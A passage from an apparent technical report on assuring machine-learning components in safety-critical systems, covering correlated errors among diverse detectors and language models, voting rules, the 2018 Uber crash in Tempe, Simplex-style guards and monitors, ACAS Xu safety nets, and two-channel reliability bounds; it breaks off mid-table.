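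The researchers recorded 2,000 images from a car's central camera in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested all 21 pairs of seven widely used detectors. For any pair, the errors of the two detectors add up to (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty). This makes it possible to work out the average error of the two detectors and compare the joint errors with independence:

| Pair | Average error of the two | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured |
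|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | at most 3.9% | 7.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | at most 3.4% | 9.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | at most 3.6% | 14.5% |

FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair. The two YOLO detectors, which come from the same design family, shared twice as many errors. Across all 21 pairs, joint errors were at least 1.8 to 4.1 times as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently. Architecture mattered more here than in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, presumably because these detectors differ by much more than one layer.

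Each added detector helped less than the one before. In the main series of tests, YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects. The share that every detector got wrong fell to 9.6% with two detectors, 6.8% with three, 5.0% with four and 4.4% with five. If five detectors of similar quality failed independently, they would all be wrong on well under 0.1% of objects. When YOLOv8n alone was used from five camera positions, each 30 cm from the next, it was wrong on 9.7% of objects from all five.

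Nagao and Machida suggest choosing a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones, since its correct detections then differ most from theirs. This advice needs care because certainty also falls when a detector is bad. The measures count false detections as well as missed objects, and a false detection counts as covered if the other detectors do not repeat it, so the 4.4% is not a rate of missed pedestrians. All the images came from one simulated town.

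### Models with a common ancestry

Few developers now train a large perception model from scratch. Two channels that start from different pretrained base models should not share flaws specific to one of them, but base models have much in common. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared the errors of different models on tables, images and text and found positive correlations throughout. Errors overlapped more between models with similar architectures. Even with different base models, the frequency of errors followed similar trends across the datasets.

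The largest comparisons use language models, because so many are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 349 models in its largest set. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. But these and the other measured characteristics explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An assessor therefore can't rule out shared failures just because the components come from different suppliers.

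More accurate models also shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, did not appear to make errors much more diverse. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that, in conventional programs, the faults that remain after improvement are more likely to be shared.

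In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. According to the paper, the correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Answering exam questions and making forecasts are very different from detecting a cyclist at night, so these figures can't replace measurements on perception models. But they do undermine the assumption that better models from different companies will make different mistakes.

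### Inputs that defeat every version

Some inputs contain too little information for any network to handle correctly. A child behind a parked van does not appear in the camera image, and a second camera beside the first would not capture the child either. In the difficulty model, almost every version a team could build would fail on such a demand.

Networks with different architectures also tend to do poorly on the same rare inputs. Training improves a score averaged over all the examples, and a situation that occurs in a handful of frames out of millions hardly affects that score. A different objective that gives rare cases more weight can help, provided that the data contain some.

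Training data often contain no examples of a rare dangerous situation, and having each team collect its own data may not fix this. Suppose that such a situation appears at random in one frame out of every ten million, and that two teams each collect a million frames. Each team has about a 90% chance of recording no example, so there is about an 82% chance that both training sets lack one, even if they share no images.

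An attacker can also cause shared failures deliberately, using adversarial inputs. If an attacker changes an image slightly so that one network misclassifies it, other networks that perform the same task often misclassify it too. Networks trained on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns, including faint ones that people do not notice, so disturbing one pattern can cause errors in all of them. An attacker can also design a single image against several known models at once to try to make an unknown one fail. Gottschalk and colleagues mention earlier work that selected ensemble members for their diversity, partly to resist such attacks. A second type of sensor is a more obvious obstacle, since a printed sticker that causes errors in classifying camera images need not change what a lidar measures. But because an attacker chooses the inputs, a failure rate measured on random inputs does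 not predict how often an attack will succeed.

### How a combination rule can waste diversity

Coverage is an upper limit that only a perfect combination rule would reach, because a correct version helps only if the system acts on its answer. Nagao and Machida tried three simpler rules. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector reports, the consensus rule keeps those reported by at least half, and the unanimous rule keeps only those reported by all. They scored the results by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that rewards correct detections, penalises false ones and has a maximum of 1.

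Coverage rose from 0.806 with one detector to 0.956 with five. Under the unanimous rule, however, mAP fell from 0.522 to 0.410. Under the affirmative rule, mAP reached 0.588 with four detectors and dropped to 0.563 with five, while RetinaNet, one of the five, scored 0.588 alone. Even the group of three with the highest coverage had an mAP of only 0.412 under the unanimous rule, worse than any of its members alone.

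mAP is not a safety score, and a designer may accept more false detections in order to miss fewer people. For that purpose the affirmative rule is the natural choice, because it matches a 1-out-of-2 system: the car brakes if either channel detects an obstacle. Its cost is unnecessary braking.

Majority voting has a different weakness, because channels that fail together can win the vote if they give the same wrong answer. When their wrong answers differ, the system can at least detect the disagreement. Bloomfield and colleagues recall that this distinction mattered in character recognition experiments from the late 1990s. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with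 90.5% for the best single model.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose voting for self-driving cars. Byzantine fault tolerance is a technique from distributed computing that lets 3*f* + 1 computers reach agreement even if *f* of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. In their example, four modules classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, a fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The fifth module is wrong in the example, so the vote prevents needless braking. But the car would also drive on if the fifth module were the only one that was right. The guarantee holds only while no more than *f* modules are wrong, and deVadoss and Artzt rely on diverse designs to keep the number that low. A gap in everyone's training data could exceed it at once.

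### Two sensors on a golf cart

When two channels disagree, there is no majority. The TIGARS golf cart, described by Bloomfield and colleagues, measured the distance to obstacles with a lidar and a stereo camera, which calculates distance from the difference between two images. If the measurements disagreed, the cart could not tell from that alone which one was wrong. The designers could have added a third channel, but instead they gave more weight to the lidar as long as the object detectors had found a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a check.

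This arrangement is reasonable, but it gives up part of the benefit of diversity. It is weakest when the lidar is wrong and the camera is right, and only a study of how their failures overlap would show how often that happens. Because the lidar's priority depends on a vehicle being detected, the distance function also depends partly on the object detectors, so the two functions are less separate than they look.

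Laboratory tests revealed problems with both sensors. The cart sometimes judged an object at a fixed, safe distance to be too close, and a single braking signal then brought it to a complete stop. The team proposed waiting for several braking signals in a row before stopping, which would prevent some false stops but slightly delay real ones.

The lidar was also part of a safety monitor meant to cover the camera's blind spot, but in some tests it failed to detect an obstacle there or measured the obstacle's distance poorly. Since the camera could not see that area, the cart effectively had only one channel there. Counting a vehicle's sensors can therefore overstate its redundancy, and an assessor needs to know which sensors can detect a given hazard in a given place.

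### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the automated driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash.

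The system combined information from the three types of sensor to classify each object and predict its path. It gave some sensors priority over others, and newer observations priority over older ones. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated any object classified as "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
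|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
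| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted a collision too late to steer around her. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when its operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the wheel an instant before impact. The car's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system might have been another layer of defence, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving.

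The failure came from the way the system combined and used its measurements. Her successive positions showed that she was moving towards the car's lane, however the system classified her. The sensors' different strengths did not help because every detection had to pass through a single classification that kept changing.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. The company told investigators that the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made this claim about an accident it already knew in detail, but arithmetic suggests the car had time to stop. It was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the software's own braking limits.

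### Better on average, but not safe enough

Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, usually beat their members on average. In the experiment with five views of a digit, the best single network was right 82% of the time and the combination 89%. Nagao and Machida's best result with the consensus rule, a mAP of 0.609 from four detectors, was slightly better than any single detector's. There is also a mathematical reason to expect an improvement, because when several models estimate a number, such as the distance to a car, the squared error of their average is never greater than the average of their squared errors. The average may still be less accurate than the best model, but a designer often can't tell in advance which model will be best.

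Bloomfield and colleagues tried a different kind of ensemble on a model car. One network detected whether the car was on a straight or a corner and passed control to a specialist network for that part of the track. Steering predictions improved significantly in offline tests, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

For a safety argument, the joint failures matter most. Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximate formula for two channels that each have a small probability of failure *p* and a correlation ρ between their failures:

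P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from 1 in a million to about 1 in 91,000. A correlation of 0.25, close to the average for the five views of a digit, raises it to about 1 in 4,000, so the second channel reduces failures only fourfold. These correlations come from networks that failed on at least 9% of their inputs, and the failures of much more reliable channels might be more or less correlated. Still, the formula shows that multiplying the channels' failure rates is roughly right only when the correlation is very small.

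A good average can also hide joint failures. Suppose that three detectors all fail on the same 1 image in 1,000, and that each fails independently on 1% of the remaining images. A majority vote then makes about one-eighth as many errors as a single detector. Multiplying the three measured error rates would put the rate of joint failure at about 1 image in 750,000, but the true rate is about 1 in 1,000. A test set of 1,000 random images has a 37% chance of containing none of the images on which all three are certain to fail.

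## When can a conventional guard be assured separately from the ML it guards?

Diverse ML components fail together too often to meet a demanding safety target, so a guard made of conventional software usually has to meet it. Engineers can assure such a guard without assuring the ML if the guard detects the hazard by its own means, acts early enough for its fallback to work, and shares no dependency with the ML whose failure would make both fail.

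### How a guard works

A guard repeats a short cycle. It reads its sensors and estimates the state of the vehicle or plant, such as position and speed. It then compares that state with a safe envelope, the range of states the designers have shown to be acceptable. The primary system stays in control while the state is well inside the envelope. When the state nears the edge, the guard cuts off the primary system's commands and hands control to a fallback, usually a much simpler controller.

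The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, arranges this cycle so that engineers can prove it safe. The proof assumes nothing about the primary system, so it holds even if that system issues the worst possible command at any moment. The proof covers only the guard's sensing, the switching rule and the fallback, all of which can be conventional.

The proof holds only if the fallback can recover from every state in which switching can occur. Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The guard may leave the primary system in control only if the system is certain to stay in *R* until the next chance to switch, whatever the primary system commands. A state can be safe now and still lie outside *R*. For example, a drone that is 10 metres inside the boundary of its permitted airspace and flying outwards at 15 metres per second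 has not broken any rule, but it can't stop in time.

Suppose this drone can brake at 3 m/s², braking starts up to half a second after a measurement, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. At a steady 15 m/s, the drone covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 37.5 metres while braking. Adding the position error, the guard has to switch 50 metres from the boundary. But if the primary system accelerates the drone towards the boundary at 4 m/s² during the delay, the drone reaches 17 m/s before braking starts, and the distance grows to 61 metres. If a tailwind also cuts the braking to 2 m/s², it grows to 85 metres. A guard set to 50 metres would pass every test in calm air at a steady speed, but could fail if the primary system accelerated towards the boundary or a tailwind weakened the braking.

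The fallback must also cope with whatever state the primary system leaves, such as a nearly empty battery. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, argues that control will probably pass to a person, because designers would have used conventional software in the first place if it could do the AI's whole job. That person must be able to recover from every state in which the guard might hand over control, including those that leave only a second or two to act.

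Sometimes the designer doesn't need detection, because ordinary software can cap a command or a physical stop can limit the flow through a valve. Engineers can then show that every output still possible is safe. Adelard considers this feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems. It also points out that the same argument would hold for a random number generator, so the designer needs other evidence that the ML is worth having.

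### Where the guard gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the local model from the domain model, which describes how the things in the local model move and interact. Engineers can verify software that uses a domain model, so whether they can assure the guard depends mostly on the local model. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard is assured and uses no ML for perception or action, and "unassuredly guarded" if the guard depends on ML.

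A guard that reads the primary system's local model inherits that model's perception errors, such as a missing pedestrian. A proof of the guard's code would still be valid, because it shows only that the car avoids everything in the model. Adding more checks on the same model would not fix these errors.

However, a guard can enforce a geofence, a boundary in space that a vehicle must not cross, without relying on the ML's perception. Suppose a drone's ML controller mistakes one landmark for another and steers towards the boundary. The guard gets the drone's position from a conventional navigation system that doesn't use the camera images, so the mistake doesn't affect its calculation. When the guard detects that the drone is too close to the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. Bloomfield and Rushby note that similar "virtual cages" can guard many robots.

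The guard needs navigation that is separate from the primary system's. If both use one satellite receiver, an attacker who feeds it false signals can lead the drone out of its airspace while the guard still calculates that the drone is inside.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven architectures, which differ mainly in where each guard gets its local model:

| Architecture | Can engineers assure it? |
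|---|---|
| 1. ML perception and ML action, no guard | No |
| 2. As 1, with an assured backup guard that has its own conventional sensing | Yes, where crude sensing is enough, as with a geofence |
| 3. As 1, with a conventional action guard that reads the primary system's local model | No, because perception errors reach the guard |
| 4. The action guard of 3 and the assured backup of 2 | Yes, through the backup; the action guard should reduce demands on it |
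| 5. As 3, but the action guard has its own local model from a second, diverse ML perception system | No, because neither model is assured |
| 6. Diverse ML perception systems that build one local model for both the primary system and the action guard | Weakly |
| 7. As 6, with the assured backup of 2 | Yes, through the backup, with some assurance that demands on it will be few |

All three designs with strong assurance have a backup that uses no ML. If engineers can verify the backup thoroughly enough that it is probably free of faults, they can make very strong claims for the whole system. But the table is based on the assumption that the backup can detect the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the backup's coverage and the acceptability of its interventions need careful justification for a self-driving car.

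Their preference for one jointly built model over two separate ones is questionable. They favour the joint model because the way diverse perception systems contribute to it gives some grounds for trusting it, whereas two separate models that nobody compares remain unassured. But if the models are separate, a pedestrian whom the primary system misses may still appear in the guard's model. A flaw in how a joint model combines its inputs affects both the primary system and the guard, and the Tempe crash showed how harmful such a flaw can be.

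### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

A guard can watch what goes into the ML, what happens inside it or what comes out. Adelard calls these guards environment, health and behaviour monitors. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used the same division in safety argument templates they wrote for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory.

An environment monitor checks that the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is specified to work. This is easy for a temperature range but much harder for a rule such as "daylight images only", because software has to determine the lighting from the image. The written ODD may also be wider than the conditions in which the ML works well, which depend partly on its training data. A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data, but it then depends on the same data as the ML. If that data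 misrepresents operating conditions, the monitor's definition of a normal input will also be wrong. Adelard concludes that designers should not rely heavily on such monitors at present.

To monitor the environment more conventionally, a designer can choose a narrower ODD that simple instruments can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter. The most restrictive option is to let the ML act only on inputs it has already handled correctly in tests. Adelard objects that this gives up much of the benefit of ML, which lies in handling new inputs.

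A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the ML, usually by measuring confidence. Developers can train a network to produce a confidence value, calculate one from the strength of its output, or test whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. In almost every case the measure is part of the ML or depends on its outputs. A gap in the training data that makes a network misclassify an object can therefore also produce a high confidence value for the wrong answer. Adelard warns against treating such a value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability.

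A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against limits known to be safe. It is the easiest of the three to build without ML because it only has to rule out dangerous outputs, not identify the correct one. In some applications, conventional software can test a whole plan before anyone uses it, for example by running it on a digital twin, a simulation of the particular plant. The ML can then produce many bad plans for each good one without causing harm. This protection depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which could contain the same wrong assumptions as the ML.

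One monitor can do two of these jobs. For example, a geofence limits a vehicle's behaviour and can also keep it in surroundings its developers have tested it for.

To decide when a monitor should intervene, Adelard defines three regions:

- The *safe region* contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. Engineers derive it from the hazard analysis and the safety requirements.
- The *effective region* contains the conditions in which the supplier's specifications and tests indicate that the system does its job well.
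- The *operational envelope* contains the conditions expected in normal use, and should lie inside both of the others.

For a survey drone, the safe region might be the permitted block of airspace and the effective region daylight over farmland. The operational envelope might be daytime flights over a few fields in the middle of the block. If a flight runs into dusk, the drone leaves the effective region while still in the safe one. Adelard wants the monitors to intervene when either safety or effectiveness is at risk, although a system that can tolerate the problem may recover without help.

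The effective region is the least certain of the three. Adelard warns that ML can perform badly at isolated points inside a region where it otherwise does well, so the region's real boundary is more irregular than a diagram suggests. The safe region also needs a margin. In the example above, the guard has to act up to 85 metres inside the permitted airspace, because if it acts later, the fallback may be unable to stop the drone before it leaves that airspace.

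### What the guard and the ML must not share

The guard's cycle can be used as a checklist for causes of failure that it may share with the ML. The guard reads sensors, builds a local model and compares the result with an envelope that came from requirements and assumptions about the ODD, and perhaps from training data. The comparison needs a computer and power, and the intervention needs actuators, such as brakes or valves. The people and tools that produced all of these are also possible shared causes.

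| Shared item | How it could defeat both | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare, jamming or a loose cable gives both the same wrong reading | Give the guard its own sensor, preferably of another type |
| Local model | An object missing from the model is missing for both | Let the guard build a simpler model from its own sensors |
| Requirements | Neither protects against a hazard that nobody listed | Have a separate team analyse the hazards for the guard |
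| ODD assumptions | Both rely on a dry road or a calm day | Prove the guard safe under worse conditions than the ODD allows |
| Training data | A learned monitor has the same gaps as the ML | Keep learned parts out of the assured guard |
| Computing platform | A crash or an overloaded processor stops both | Run the guard on separate hardware |
| Power | One failed supply disables both | Use a separate supply, or a fallback that engages when power is lost |
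| Actuators | A jammed brake obeys neither | Provide a second way to stop, or assure the shared part to the full target |
| Staff | One person's misunderstanding enters both designs | Use different developers and reviewers |
| Tools | A faulty compiler or coding model puts the same error in both | Use different tools, or verify what they produce |

Few designs can separate the guard from the ML completely. In a car, for example, both depend on the same tyres. Anything they share has to meet the safety target by itself. If a shared power supply fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and leaves the system unprotected, the whole system's probability of failure on demand can't be below 1 in 10,000, however good the guard is.

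A guard can fail because it shares requirements with the ML it guards, even if it is separate in every other way. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A guard designed to prevent collisions would not detect this problem, even with its own sensors, computer and power supply.

Separation also has drawbacks. In the golf-cart project, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend monitors where feasible, but tell designers to weigh the benefits of diversity against extra complexity and a larger attack surface (more places where an intruder could get in). A guard can also cause harm by intervening at the wrong moment, so its assurance case has to cover false interventions as well as missed ones.

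### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, shows how much a guard can guarantee when engineers know the correct answer for every input. It chooses once a second between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, based on the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best choice for a grid of situations in advance and stored the results in lookup tables. The tables take up about 4 GB, too much for the computers on most aircraft. Other researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the size to about 150 MB but introduced errors.

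Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks and added a safety net, which contains the parts of the original tables that cover situations where a network might be wrong. They built it before flight in the following steps:

1. They divided the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the grid values of the tables.
2. For each box, they worked out which advisories the tables could give and which the network could give anywhere inside it.
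3. The box passed if the network could give only advisories that the tables also give there.
4. They stored every box that failed, together with the matching part of the tables.

During flight, a check module tests whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

The second step needs formal verification, because a box contains infinitely many points. DeepPoly, a fast tool, calculates a region that is certain to contain all of the network's possible outputs for a box. This region may be too large, so DeepPoly marks each box as either "passes" or "unknown". Two exact tools, Reluplex and Planet, then examined the unknown boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network design, and the exact tools took 48 to 63 hours.

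To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only the case with no vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes instead of about 37 billion. They report that the failed boxes take up about 4 kB for each of the two network designs they selected, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, attribute safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same paper. All of these sizes are far smaller than the networks, which take up more than 100 MB.

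Average accuracy would have been a poor substitute for this check. Beyond 10,000 feet, the tables give "clear of conflict" in 95% of cases, so a network can easily score well there. At short range, where a wrong turn matters most, the advisories vary much more and the networks were less accurate.

The guarantee has two limits that follow from the checklist. The network and the safety net receive the same measurements, so an error in the measured distance to the other aircraft affects both. They also share a specification, since the tables define what counts as correct. If the tables recommend a bad turn, the complete system will recommend it too, because the safety net removes only the error that the network adds to the tables.

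*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later applied general patterns for assurance cases to the same example. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied networks for an early version of ACAS Xu in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the network's next input. They found the networks unsafe, which supports the decision not to use such networks alone.

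Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published the first open-source safety nets. They used two simplified systems, one that advises horizontal turns and one that advises climbs and descents, and checked the networks at every grid point:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
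| Points where the network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The stored corrections cover every grid point where a network is wrong, so the combined system is right at every grid point. A worse network would need more corrections but would not make the system less correct. A decision took less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, far below the one second available.

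Checking points gives a weaker guarantee than checking boxes. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, while the original tables interpolate between neighbouring points. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the extension to continuous regions for later work. They also warn that a full-size version would be much larger, because their horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second and the real one must cover a wide range of speeds.

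The saving in memory is also less impressive than it looks, so the experiment is better evidence for a method of assurance than for a need for ML. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the 4 GiB that the full tables need. But if the system only answers at grid points, a plain table with one byte per point would hold every advisory in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both tables would be smaller than the published safety nets and would need no neural network, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

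The method applies to other tasks only if they have a complete specification. ACAS Xu is unusual because a table of the right answers exists but takes up too much memory. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

### Guarding an aircraft as it taxis

Cofer and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, demonstrated a system in which a neural network used camera images to guide an aircraft along the ground. This is a perception task, so nobody can check the network against a table of correct answers. They surrounded the network with several diverse monitors, used formal methods to generate critical high-assurance components, and based the arrangement on a published aviation standard for run-time assurance. In the demonstration, the system stayed safe even when the network was defective.

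A conventional guard is much better suited to aircraft taxiing than to driving in traffic. The main requirement, staying close to the centreline, is a limit on position, roughly like a geofence, and satellite or inertial navigation can check it without interpreting images. The aircraft also moves slowly, and stopping is usually a safe fallback. The guard would not protect against a vehicle that has strayed onto the taxiway, because the aircraft can hit it while on the centreline. A taxiing demonstration shows that the monitors handled the defects that occurred during it, but doesn't give a failure rate for other defects.

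Katz and colleagues (2021) later tried to verify the steering network itself. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, they trained a second network to produce the image that the camera would plausibly record at each position. This let them analyse a small set of positions instead of a vast set of images, and prove that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce. A shadow or a patch of snow that it can't produce could still mislead the controller, which is a good reason to keep a guard that doesn't use the camera.

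### Crude guards and the layer in between

Critics object that a guard simple enough to verify is too crude for everyday use. Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously for cars. Automatic emergency braking deals mainly with forward collisions, but a US study of 5.9 million accidents found 37 categories, and hard braking is not a good response to all of them. The guard also affects normal driving, because the primary system may have to reject a manoeuvre it has correctly calculated to be safe and choose a worse one to avoid setting off the emergency brakes.

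False alarms add up because a guard makes many decisions. If it checks for obstacles ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it brakes for no reason about every 28 hours of driving. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as the golf-cart team proposed, would reduce false alarms, but a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels another 1.5 metres for each extra tenth of a second. Making the guard less sensitive can also cause it to miss real obstacles.

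Bloomfield and Rushby also argue for simple guards. Many different events can lead to an accident, but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, essentially braking or swerving, so the guard may not need to know why an object is in the way. This argument is persuasive for a solid obstacle straight ahead, but weaker for a car approaching from the side, where the guard has to predict the other car's path and braking may be the wrong choice.

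Their main reply is to add an ML-based middle layer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant. Existing proposals include Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which aims to keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. But these proposals check only actions, and they use the primary system's local model, so they inherit that model's errors.

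The middle layer therefore needs its own perception. This can be simpler than the primary system's, because it doesn't have to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian or work out where somebody is looking. It could treat everything simply as an object and draw a generous safety box around it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that this simpler model would be more trustworthy, but say that credible assurance for it would be hard to provide. Two models of the same street also tend to differ, which can cause another kind of false alarm.

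Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to build a single model by prediction. The system uses its current model to predict what the sensors should measure next, and corrects the model when the measurements differ. A large difference triggers slower and more careful reasoning. For example, if a vehicle the system has been tracking suddenly disappears, a white truck that the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds may be blocking the view. The system can add a possible truck to its model and change lanes as a precaution. This architecture is a proposal, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest confidence in its ML parts.

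Testing can support the modest claim that emergency interventions are rare enough to be tolerable. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, about 4,600 representative hours without an intervention would support a rate below 1 in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence. The same number of hours would provide almost no evidence about the rate of fatal accidents. The middle layer can therefore make a crude backup acceptable, but it can't make up for hazards that the backup fails to detect.

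Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception to deal with other vehicles and pedestrians on a public road but doesn't need it on its own isolated track.

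## How can evidence about two channels be combined into one failure probability?

Even with an assured guard, the assessor still needs one figure for the whole system. Suppose that two channels each have a pfd of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor knows nothing about how their failures overlap. The pair's pfd could be anywhere from 0, if the channels never fail on the same demand, to 1 in 10,000, if they always fail together. A cautious assessor therefore has to claim 1 in 10,000, which gives no credit for the second channel.

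Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a better bound for pairs in which one channel is very simple. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when one of them helped assess the reactor protection system at Sizewell B. The primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system was simple enough that it might have had no design faults, and a regulator might accept this as highly probable, though not as certain.

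### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Perfect differs from correct, which means matching a written specification that may be wrong. The probability of non-perfection (pnp) is the chance that the channel has any fault that could cause such a failure, even on only one demand in a billion.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The bound follows in four steps:

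1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so a system failure requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might work on some of the demands that defeat A. To be safe, the assessor assumes that it never does.
4. B was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. If the assessor knows the two probabilities, learning that A has failed on this demand therefore does not change the chance that B is imperfect.

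The fourth step allows multiplication:

pfd(system) ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B)

If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B has a pnp of 1 in 100, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain the fourth step with two urns. The first holds every demand the system could meet, and its black balls are the demands on which A fails. The second holds every program that B's developers might have produced, and its black balls are the imperfect ones. Developing B corresponds to drawing one ball from the second urn, each demand corresponds to drawing one from the first, and neither draw affects the other.

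The same reasoning does not work with B's pfd in place of its pnp. Whether B fails depends on the demand, so the covariance in the difficulty model applies again.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over guards that the developers might have built. Out of 100 such guards, 99 are perfect and their systems never fail. The other may be useless, and its system would then fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If an operator installs the same guard software in a thousand drones, there is a 1% chance that they all have the imperfect guard. The average is a sound basis for deciding whether to accept the design, but failures would not be spread evenly over fleets.

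### What evidence supports each factor

The assessor estimates the pfd of channel A by statistical testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for pfds down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the tests are representative and detect every failure. If the assessor doubts either condition, the estimate has to be higher. A failure during testing also raises the estimate, but it doesn't rule A out.

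For B, the assessor needs evidence that covers every demand, hard or easy, such as a formal specification of the safety properties, a machine-checked proof that the software satisfies it, and exhaustive analysis of the code. The pnp then reflects what could be wrong with the proof. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, lists unsound tools, wrong or incomplete specifications, and gaps between what the engineers specified and what they verified. If a test or an analysis finds a fault in B at this stage, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel.

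They suggest that a pnp between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for well-verified software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. The pnp is therefore a judgement about a development process, based on much less data than the pfd of A. Their example uses 1 in 100, the cautious end of the range.

The bound covers only the two channels. If a complicated switch decides which channel is in control, a fault in the switch can defeat both, so the connection between the channels has to be as simple as possible.

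### When doubts about the two channels are linked

The assessor never knows the two probabilities exactly, and doubts about one may go with doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the hazards properly, and thinks that a misunderstanding would make both channels worse:

| | Hazards understood (90%) | Hazards misunderstood (10%) | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
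| pfd of A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 920 |
| pnp of B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 92 |
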